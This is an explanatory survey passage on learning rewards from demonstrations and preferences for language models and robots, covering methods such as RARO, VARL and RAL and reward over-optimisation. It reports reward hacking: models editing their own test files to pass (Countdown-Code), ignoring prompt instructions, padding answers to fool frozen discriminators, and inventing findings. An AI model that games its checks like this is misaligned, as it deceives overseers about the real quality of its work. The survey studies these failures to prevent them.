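*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that makes the driver brake as a hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light. If the learner cannot detect the hazard, more recordings will not help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) describes another case that more data cannot fix, in which the policy can calculate part of the correct answer exactly by copying one of its inputs, so the shortcut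 solves the training problem perfectly.

Practice can correct the brake-light error if the error has visible consequences. A car that brakes only when its brake light is already on will run into things in the simulator, and a discriminator can distinguish these states from the expert's. The policy can then learn through reinforcement learning that braking for a pedestrian leads to more expert-like states. De Haan and colleagues use interaction more selectively, first learning policies that rely on different sets of inputs, then using practice or questions to the expert to identify which policy relies on the right causes.

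This works only if the simulator contains pedestrians and the learner can see them. As with the wet floor, a discriminator doesn't help when the expert acts on something hidden from the learner. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) makes this point about moment matching in general, and has to adapt the method before using it.

The problem persists in newer systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the spoken or written instruction. It also notes that the only general remedy is to ask the expert, as DAgger does, which takes a lot of effort, and that other remedies have each been specific to one known case.

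### Where practice does not help

Practice covers only the states the learner can reach from the starting points, goals and camera views used in training. Suppose the living-room robot always started by the sofa, in both the demonstrations and the simulator, and its owner now puts it down in the kitchen. The theory behind GAIL and DAgger gives no guarantee there, because both methods prepare the learner only for the mistakes it makes on a familiar task.

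Adding the kitchen to the simulator may be enough. The discriminator gives higher rewards for reaching states that resemble the demonstrations, so the robot can learn to get from the kitchen to the demonstrated route. But a new goal requires new demonstrations. If every demonstration ends at the front door, the discriminator will penalise a robot that practises going to the back door. A new camera view causes the same problem, because the discriminator can distinguish the learner from the demonstrator by the view alone.

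Researchers measured such failures in the obstacle tests of safety barriers. GAIL without a barrier often collided when they added a wall or rearranged the obstacles. On the real robot it never reached the goal, although the move from simulation to reality may partly explain this. Adversarial imitation does sometimes work in unfamiliar situations. For example, the humanoid that learned to climb a box from a recording also climbed a taller one.

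Policies trained on human preferences have some of the same protection as GAIL policies, because they also act in the environment during training. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people kept judging new clips of the policy's current behaviour, so their feedback covered the states that the learner reached, as in DAgger. They only had to pick the better clip, whereas DAgger requires the expert to supply the right action.

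In the usual procedure for language models, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, the model writes answers to a set of prompts and the learned reward scores them. The model therefore practises continuing from its own words, including its mistakes, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the preceding words always come from the demonstrator. But a prompt unlike any in the set is a new starting state, and practice on other prompts doesn't guarantee that the model will answer it well.

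The preference reward has an advantage here because it can score answers to new prompts, so developers can continue training on them without the new demonstrations GAIL would need. The scores may be wrong, though, since a reward network can also rely on the wrong clue. It remains unclear which kind of policy copes better before any retraining. T-REX's wins over GAIL don't settle the question, because the researchers tested both methods in the same games used for training. A fairer test would start both policies in the same unfamiliar states after equal amounts of human help.

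## Can demonstrations supply the reward for training language models?

Many organisations already have large collections of good answers, such as customer-service transcripts or doctors' diagnoses. Developers usually train models on them by supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning. IRL and adversarial imitation can instead learn a reward from these answers and score the model's own answers with it during training, without human comparisons or a program to check the results.

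### Text generation as a decision process

For a language model, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token to it, so the dynamics are known exactly. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, point out that this makes practice easy. A robot needs a simulator or many hours of physical movement to practice, but a language model can write answers to its training prompts at any time and lacks only a reward for them.

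Known dynamics also rule out dynamics shift within an answer. After "the sky", the token "is" always leads to "the sky is", so a learned reward can't fail because an action has started to lead somewhere else. (An agent that uses software tools has no such guarantee, because the tools may change.)

Covariate shift remains, because fine-tuning gives the model no practice at continuing its own text. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) describe one symptom in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*. Braverman and colleagues found in 2019 that a model's average uncertainty about the next token grows as its answer gets longer, even if the model predicts human text well. This uncertainty would stay level if the model's text were statistically the same as human text.

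Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, fine-tuning token by token also makes the complete demonstrated answers as probable as possible. With unlimited data, a model that could represent the writer exactly would match the writer's distribution of answers, but a real model has to compromise. According to Sun and van der Schaar, fine-tuning and adversarial training both match the distribution of answers, but they use different divergences. Fine-tuning heavily penalises a model for giving any demonstrated answer a low probability, so the model spreads its probability over everything in the data. Other divergences let it concentrate on the answers it can produce well.

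### Two early methods

One way to get a reward is to train a discriminator to separate the demonstrations from the model's answers, but it may learn to recognise the writer instead of the quality of the writing. Sun and van der Schaar therefore first fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations, then trained the discriminator to separate the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Because the two models are closely related, the differences between their answers should mostly reflect what the demonstrations taught. Sun and van der Schaar then kept the discriminator fixed and used it to pick the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. They left alternating training of the model and discriminator to future work, as Wiliński and colleagues note.

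In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wulfmeier and colleagues started from inverse soft Q-learning, the method behind IQ-Learn. A language model already computes a function that can serve as IQ-Learn's $Q$: the scores it gives to every possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. With $V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, the log-probability of a token is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ and its reward is $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. On recorded data, the objective then takes roughly the form

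$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \lambda\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, and the second penalises large rewards. Adding a constant to all the scores in a state doesn't change the first term, since the probabilities stay the same. The penalty removes this freedom by linking each state's value to the next one's. Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves only fine-tuning, so this kind of IRL is fine-tuning with an extra penalty and doesn't require the model to practise.

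### A critic that compares answers

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but most demonstrations contain only the answer. Fine-tuning on bare answers trains a model to respond without reasoning. To make an answer $a$ to a question $q$ more probable while keeping the reasoning $z$, a developer would have to add up the probabilities of every possible line of reasoning,

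$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(z, a \mid q),$$

which is far too many to compute. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid the sum with IRL. They learn a reward that depends only on the question and the answer, and reinforcement learning finds reasoning that leads to well-rewarded answers.

Their derivation adds a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model. The best policy for a reward $r$ is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\exp(r(q,a)/\beta)$. To make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible under that policy, the reward's parameters $\phi$ should follow the gradient

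$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\phi\, r(q,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi\, r(q,a)\big]\Big).$$

Maximum-entropy IRL has the same gradient, with feature counts in place of the reward's derivatives. Zeng and colleagues interpret a similar objective as an adversarial game, in which the reward learns to tell demonstrations from the model's answers and the policy learns to produce answers that are harder to tell apart from demonstrations.

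In Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, the reward comes from a critic, a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. In their first version, the critic judged one answer at a time. This became unstable as the policy improved, because once the critic could no longer tell the policy's answers from the expert's, its rewards became random.

RARO therefore shows the critic two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy. The critic can pick either answer as the expert's or declare a tie. It receives 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, while the policy receives 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. In most of the experiments, a tie gave the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6. With these values, the critic does best to call a tie whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. A policy that matches the expert then gets a steady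 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 at random. During training, the critic settled into calling a tie about 70% of the time.

The same language model serves as both policy and critic. Cai and colleagues train it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Half of the critic's training pairs come from a replay buffer, a store of the policy's past answers. Without the buffer, the policy can cycle through a few ways of fooling the critic, returning to each one after the critic has lost the ability to detect it.

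The researchers tested RARO on three tasks, using Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems, and the researchers used only the final answers from it. The third task is to write a poem from a short description. The demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 was the judge.

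| Training method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion: wins against the human poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Best other method without a checker | 40.4% | 49.3% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | No checker exists |

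On DeepMath, the best method besides RARO rewarded reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable. Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning lowered accuracy slightly, as we might expect for multi-step problems. On Countdown, the RARO model learned to try combinations, check them and move on when they failed, which takes many tokens. With only 256 tokens for reasoning, RARO got 33.1%, less than fine-tuning, but with 4,096 tokens it reached 61.3% while fine-tuning stayed at 40.7%.

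RARO used no checker, but on DeepMath the expert answers gave it much of the information a checker uses, because they are also the correct answers. When the model's answer matches the expert's, the critic can call a tie without solving the problem. It has to judge the mathematics only when the answers differ. The critic has no such shortcut on poetry, but there all the evidence of quality comes from one language model's judgments, and the scores rose and fell during training.

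Cai and colleagues also tested the smallest model on DeepMath with one component removed at a time. The full method scored 41.3%. Accuracy fell to 39.4% with separate models for policy and critic, 38.6% without ties, 36.9% when the critic judged single answers, 35.9% when it didn't reason first and 35.4% without the replay buffer. Each score has a standard deviation of nearly 2 points, so the first two drops could be due to chance. The last two are more convincing because training visibly broke down in both cases. The critic ended up labeling everything a tie, which gave the policy nothing to learn from.

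Unlike GAIL's discriminator, the critic remains useful after training. Using it to run a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each question raised DeepMath accuracy at 7 billion parameters from about 58% to 68%. On Countdown, RARO scored 75.0% with the tournament, compared with 71.0% for the model trained with a checker under the same procedure. Training with the critic took 15% to 32% longer per step than training with a checker, and on Countdown it also needed more steps.

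### Correct answers in a human style

Where a checker does exist, it often measures only part of what people want. A programmer who asks for a bug fix wants the tests to pass but doesn't want the whole program rewritten. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two requirements by multiplying them:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \times D(x,y).$$

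VARL's reward is the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the answer passes a check and 0 if it fails. The second, $D$, is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. A correct fix that looks human might get a reward of 0.7 and a correct but unusual one 0.2, while a wrong fix gets 0 however human it looks. Of the model's answers, the discriminator trains only on those that pass the check, since it could otherwise identify the model by its mistakes.

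Multiplication limits the choice of reward formula. AIRL's $\log D - \log(1-D)$ is −1.39 at $D = 0.2$, so a correct but unusual fix would score worse than a wrong one. GAIL's formula is always positive but has no upper limit, which makes training noisier. The probability $D$ itself stays between 0 and 1. With an ideal discriminator, its average over the model's answers is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_y \frac{(\rho(y) - \pi(y))^2}{\rho(y) + \pi(y)},$$

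where $\rho(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of an answer under the demonstrations and the model. The average is highest, at one half, when the two distributions are equal. The sum is another measure of distance between distributions, the Vincze–Le Cam divergence.

For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 faulty programs, each with a human-written fix. VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%. Reinforcement learning with the tests alone was about as accurate, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. VARL's edits were about as small as the human ones.

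Training on the discriminator's score alone produced small edits but did not improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues conclude that style is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness. The size of an edit is easy to see, but judging whether the edit works requires understanding the program.

In the story-writing test, the check was a language model that compared each story with a human one. With a different language model as the judge, VARL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the comparison alone scored slightly higher but made the stories more alike. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

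The discriminator in this test worked from short summaries of plot, style and tone. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated during training. As in Żołna and colleagues' work on robot arms, someone had to choose an input that left out the irrelevant clue.

### When the checker can be fooled

Damani and colleagues' third experiment used Countdown-Code, a version of Countdown in which the model returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it. The model can get full marks by editing the test. The researchers made the problem harder by using demonstrations from another language model, which had cheated this way in 10% of them.

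With the checker as the only reward, a 3-billion-parameter model almost always learned to cheat. Cheating stayed above 96% even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, at every strength tested. The penalty applies to individual tokens, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one. VARL reduced cheating to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training with a check that could not be edited.

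The discriminator discourages cheating once the model cheats more often than the demonstrators did. Suppose 90% of the model's passing answers cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations. An ideal discriminator that looks only at this difference gives a cheating answer a reward of $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$ and an honest one 0.9. In the experiment, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell.

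Multiplication mattered here too. When the researchers added the two scores instead, a cheating answer still earned a full point from the checker.

By the same calculation, an ideal discriminator would tolerate cheating in 10% of answers, because 10% of the demonstrations contain cheating. VARL's rate of 1% is lower than this theory predicts, and the reason is unclear. If most of the demonstrators cheated, the discriminator would reward cheating. Damani and colleagues also warn that VARL may not always prevent this kind of behaviour.

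### Matching features without a discriminator

Abbeel and Ng's feature matching also has a modern version for text. Energy-based fine-tuning, the method of Jelassi and colleagues, uses a frozen copy of the language model to turn each piece of text into a long list of numbers, taken from the network's middle layers. These are the features $\phi$. The model being trained writes $n$ continuations of the same text. In the basic version, continuation $j$ earns

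$$r_j = 2\,\phi(y_j)\cdot\phi(y_{\text{human}}) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j}\phi(y_j)\cdot\phi(y_k).$$

The first term rewards similarity to the human continuation, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other attempts. Suppose the human text has features (1, 0) and the model writes one continuation with features (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). The first continuation gets a reward of 2 and the second gets 0. If both have features (1, 0), both get 0 because their average already matches the human text. As in GAIL, the signal vanishes once the match is perfect, but this method has no second network to train, so there is no adversarial game to stabilise.

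In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from programming questions with reference solutions. With this method, its accuracy on coding tests was 54.8%, compared with 48.3% after fine-tuning and 53.5% after reinforcement learning with unit tests. The method also works on raw code with no tests to run, where it reached 54.8%, compared with 50.4% for fine-tuning.

Jelassi and colleagues also measured each model's error in predicting held-out reference solutions, and the methods had very different effects. The original model scored 0.34, where lower is better. Fine-tuning lowered this to 0.29 and feature matching lowered it to 0.21, while reinforcement learning with unit tests raised it to 0.77. Feature matching therefore did better than fine-tuning on the objective that fine-tuning optimizes, even though it trained on continuations only eight tokens long. Those continuations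 gave the model practice with its own text, which fine-tuning does not provide.

The method depends on its fixed features, much as Abbeel and Ng's did. Damani and colleagues object that a discriminator can learn to detect differences nobody specified in advance, whereas a frozen network can't adapt as the model changes. But the features may not need to be very refined. Using a network with random weights reduced performance only modestly, and using a larger one with 7 billion parameters didn't improve it.

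### Imitating a closed model

The demonstrator can also be another language model. Companies often offer their best models only as a service, so outsiders see the text but not the probabilities behind it. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial imitation to train smaller models on 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat. Its method, generative adversarial distillation, uses the Bradley–Terry loss to train a discriminator to score the teacher's answer to each prompt above the student's. The student is then trained with the score of its own answer as the reward.

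The pairwise loss did better than judging single answers, although in theory it has no advantage here. GPT-4o gave a 3-billion-parameter student an average score of 48.9 with the pairwise loss and 47.9 with single-answer judging. A likely reason is that both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the discriminator can ignore differences between prompts. RARO's critic benefits from comparing answers in the same way.

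The largest student (14 billion parameters) scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and 52.1 after adversarial training. Ye and colleagues call the student comparable to its teacher, which scored 51.7, but the student was already within two points of it before training, so this test hardly separates the two. The human evaluation is stronger evidence. In almost every comparison with the original or fine-tuned models, people preferred the adversarially trained model more than half the time and the other model less than 30%.

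The fine-tuned student shared more short phrases with the teacher than the adversarially trained one did, yet scored lower. It seems to have learned the teacher's wording more than the overall quality of the teacher's answers. But adversarial training needed the discriminator to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

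### Larger judges and longer training

All these experiments used small models by the standards of 2026, with up to 7 billion parameters for RARO and feature matching, 8 billion for VARL and 14 billion for adversarial distillation. They are research tests by groups that include MIT, Harvard, Together AI and Microsoft Research, not accounts of how a leading developer trained a released model.

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) went further by making the discriminator much larger than the model it trains. The discriminator takes one answer at a time and, without writing any reasoning, estimates the probability that it is a reference answer. That probability is the only reward for a correctly formatted answer. They tested the method, RAL, on four-digit multiplication, Countdown-Code and working out a molecule's chemical formula from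 a text description of its structure.

| Task and size of trained model | Fine-tuning | Reward from a checker | RAL, judge of the same size | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6 billion | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4 billion) |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7 billion | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% (32 billion) |
| Chemical formulas, 8 billion | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32 billion) |

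These results seem to contradict Damani and colleagues, whose discriminator taught style but not correctness, although both groups used Countdown-Code. But Damani and colleagues trained for only about 117 steps (one pass through 15,000 problems, 128 at a time), while the 32-billion-parameter judge needed about 4,000 steps to overtake the checker. Bou and colleagues also used only correct demonstrations and showed the judge just the arithmetic expression and whether the test file had changed, which left little style to learn from. A short training run may therefore teach mostly style, because the model may learn correctness only after its style matches the demonstrations.

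The judge also did not have to infer the goal from examples alone, because its instructions for Countdown-Code spelled out the rules for a valid solution, and those for multiplication described the reference answers as exact products. RAL's small leads over the checker are not strong evidence that a judge is better, since Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer. On chemical formulas, plain fine-tuning beat every other method, which suggests that this task needs little explicit reasoning.

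RAL may have done better than the checker on chemical formulas because its judge can score a nearly correct formula higher than a bad one. When every answer to a prompt is wrong, a checker scores them all 0, so GRPO has no difference in scores to learn from.

For their hardest test, Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write the abstract of a US National Institutes of Health grant proposal from its title alone, using a 235-billion-parameter judge. They showed biomedical researchers pairs of abstracts, one real and one generated. The researchers mistook RAL's abstract for the real one 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the model before training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Five language models made the same mistake 35% of the time with RAL's abstracts, but at most 4% of the time with those from the other systems. Training was unstable, with several sharp drops and recoveries.

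The arguments in the later abstracts were more coherent, often building a hypothesis on preliminary findings. But the model was given only a title, so it must have invented those findings. Real proposals report preliminary results, and a judge given only the title and abstract can't distinguish real results from plausible invented ones, so it rewards the invention. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge.

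## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against a learned reward?

RAL's judge rewarded invented findings because it could not check them. Every learned reward contains errors, and reinforcement learning tends to find them because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common whether or not the score is right. The policy therefore moves towards behaviour that the reward's training data do not cover. A cloned policy drifts off the demonstrated path by accident, but here the training causes the drift, and more training makes it larger.

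Some errors do more damage than others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) starts with a harmless kind, where the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. If we pick answers that score 4 points above average, half of that is noise, so their true reward is on average only 2 points above average. The scores are exaggerated, but picking higher-scoring answers still raises the true reward.

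True quality falls when the reward model's error grows as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where the extra text helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

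Christiano and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2017. Their method normally collects comparisons of clips throughout training, but for this test they used only comparisons from the beginning, made by a program that knew the true score instead of by a person. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The early clips came from an untrained player, so they probably showed many lost points and few won ones. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

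### How true quality rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation precisely would take a very large number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

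They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model.

Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. It measures how far optimisation has moved the policy. If the initial policy has a true reward of 0, the true reward after optimisation closely follows

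$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ mainly determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how soon it turns down. For example, in best-of-$n$ with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and falls back to 0 when $d$ is 5. A developer who has only the learned reward will not notice the peak, because the learned reward keeps rising.

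Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models of all sizes did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy.

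Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the initial model. In these experiments the penalty did not raise the true reward achieved at any given distance from that model, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

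Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much it helps to add comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest true reward they could reach grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

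They also derived this growth from a simple model in which optimisation means picking good answers from a large random collection. If true rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed, and $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide information only about the answers they include, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly with the number of draws. With $p = 1$ and no limit on $K$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also suggests keeping $K$ no larger than the logarithm, because beyond that point more optimisation cannot raise the maximum gain and risks over-optimisation.

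The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. However, for the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root. The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighted sampled answers, so they do not show whether the rule holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy or when people supply the labels.

### Accurate on the data, wrong for the policy

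A learned reward can pass every ordinary test and still train a bad policy. Tien, He and colleagues showed this on three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They fitted each reward to about 52,000 comparisons, which a program labelled using the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
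|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimised the reward as intended, and the fault was in the reward.

In the feeding task, almost all the training examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. If distances in front of the mouth are positive, this reward correctly ranks a spoon 5 centimetres in front above one 20 centimetres in front. But it ranks a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth above both, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast.

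Irrelevant inputs made such mistakes more likely. In the reaching task, the true reward depended mainly on the distance to the target, and performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the arm's joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input. Higher reward-model accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably lead to better policies, and the policy sometimes got worse as accuracy rose.

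Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a learned reward's low error on the data does not guarantee low regret, which is the return a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. For example, if a reward is too high by 10 on a behaviour that makes up 0.1% of the data, and correct everywhere else, its average error is 0.01. But a policy trained on that reward may learn to repeat only that behaviour, and then the error is 10 at every step.

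One possible remedy is a pessimistic reward, which lowers the scores of behaviour that the data cover poorly. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic reward succeeds. This approach still needs data that cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

### A discriminator that favoured long answers

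Rewards learned from demonstrations have the same weakness if they stay fixed. The clearest test uses PARED, short for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations, the method of Wiliński and colleagues. Its discriminator is simple enough to inspect because it describes each answer by only eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from a language model
- the shares of five topics, based on the words in the answer
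- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The discriminator is a logistic model. It computes a weighted sum of these features, their squares and their pairwise products, and converts the sum into the probability $D$ that the answer is a demonstration. The policy's reward is $\log D$ minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters that the researchers had already fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

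One run trained the policy against discriminators that were fitted once and then frozen. The other refitted the discriminators throughout training, giving half the weight to the initial data and half to the policy's recent answers with matching demonstrations.

The frozen discriminators rewarded length. For adults, the weight was 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square. During training, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. An increase from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the estimated odds that an answer is a demonstration more than tenfold through the two length terms alone. By the end, a demonstration scored higher than a policy answer in only about 8% of pairs.

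With refitting, the average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and demonstrations scored higher in about 54% of pairs. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared the trained policies' answers with those of the original Qwen model. The table shows how often it picked the trained policy's answer, excluding ties.

| Features | Policy at the start | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
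|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Fine-tuned | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All eight | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Seven, without length | Fine-tuned | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |

The fine-tuned policy had a win rate of 79.0% before PARED, so training on the frozen reward made it considerably worse. In a direct comparison, the refitted version beat the frozen one 84.2% of the time.

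Most of this difference came from a single feature, length. Without it, freezing the discriminator made results only about one percentage point worse. A developer who had spotted the problem could therefore have removed the feature instead of refitting the discriminator. Refitting is more useful when nobody knows in advance which feature the policy will exploit.

The policy that started from the original model did not show the same growth in length, even with a frozen discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the fine-tuned policy already wrote much like the demonstrations, so the first discriminator had few real differences to learn from and may have relied on accidental ones.

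The judge may partly favour a certain style or length, and the demonstrations came from another language model rather than people. PARED also did not make the fine-tuned policy's outputs more like the demonstrations overall. During training with refitting, a measure of the distance between their features tripled from 0.0075 to 0.0236, even though the discriminator could barely tell the two apart. The higher win rate therefore does not show that closer imitation caused the improvement.

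Results also varied between models. For comparison, the researchers trained policies without a discriminator to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. This lowered the fine-tuned Qwen model's win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%, but raised a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model's from 50.1% to 75.9%. PARED raised the Gemma model's win rate to only 61.8%.

### Refitting a discriminator or refreshing a preference reward

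PARED's frozen discriminator and the frozen Pong reward both failed because the policy changed while the reward did not. Developers can update either kind of reward during training, but each kind needs different data.

Refitting a discriminator requires no new human labels, because the policy's own answers supply the new data. But the updated reward always pulls the policy back towards the demonstrations, even if the policy has started to do better than the demonstrator.

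Updating a reward learned from preferences requires new judgments of the policy's latest behaviour, which takes time and money. But judges can prefer an answer that is better than any demonstration, so the reward can keep guiding the policy after it has surpassed the demonstrators.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much refreshing should help. If developers divide the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and fit a new reward model for each, their formula predicts a gain in true reward of

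$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later found in simulation that over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it limits how far the policy can be optimised.

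As Zeng and colleagues described it in October 2026, the standard procedure for language models still fits the reward model first and then optimises the policy against it. Without later updates to the reward model, the policy can exploit any errors that model makes outside its training data.

### Is adversarial imitation immune to reward hacking?

Adversarial imitation keeps updating its reward, and Ye and colleagues come close to claiming that this makes adversarial distillation immune to the problem. They contrast it with ordinary reward models, which they call prone to reward hacking, and report no sign of hacking over thousands of training steps. However, for their evaluations they chose the version of each model with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length, so a version that had started to write overlong answers would not have appeared in the results.

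Refitting the discriminator protects against one kind of exploit. If the policy shows some visible feature more often than the demonstrations do, the next discriminator can learn to penalise it, provided it detects the difference, learns it in time and retains it later.

PARED's discriminator cannot detect anything outside its eight features. A false answer with the same scores, topics and length as a true one gets the same reward, however often the researchers refit the discriminator. A discriminator that reads the whole text can detect more but, like RAL's judge, may still be unable to check facts.

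The discriminator can also learn too slowly. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single discriminator update for each policy update leaves the reward noisy and open to hacking. The paper's remedies are to update the discriminator several times per policy update, to train it on stored examples as well as new ones, and to cap extreme rewards.

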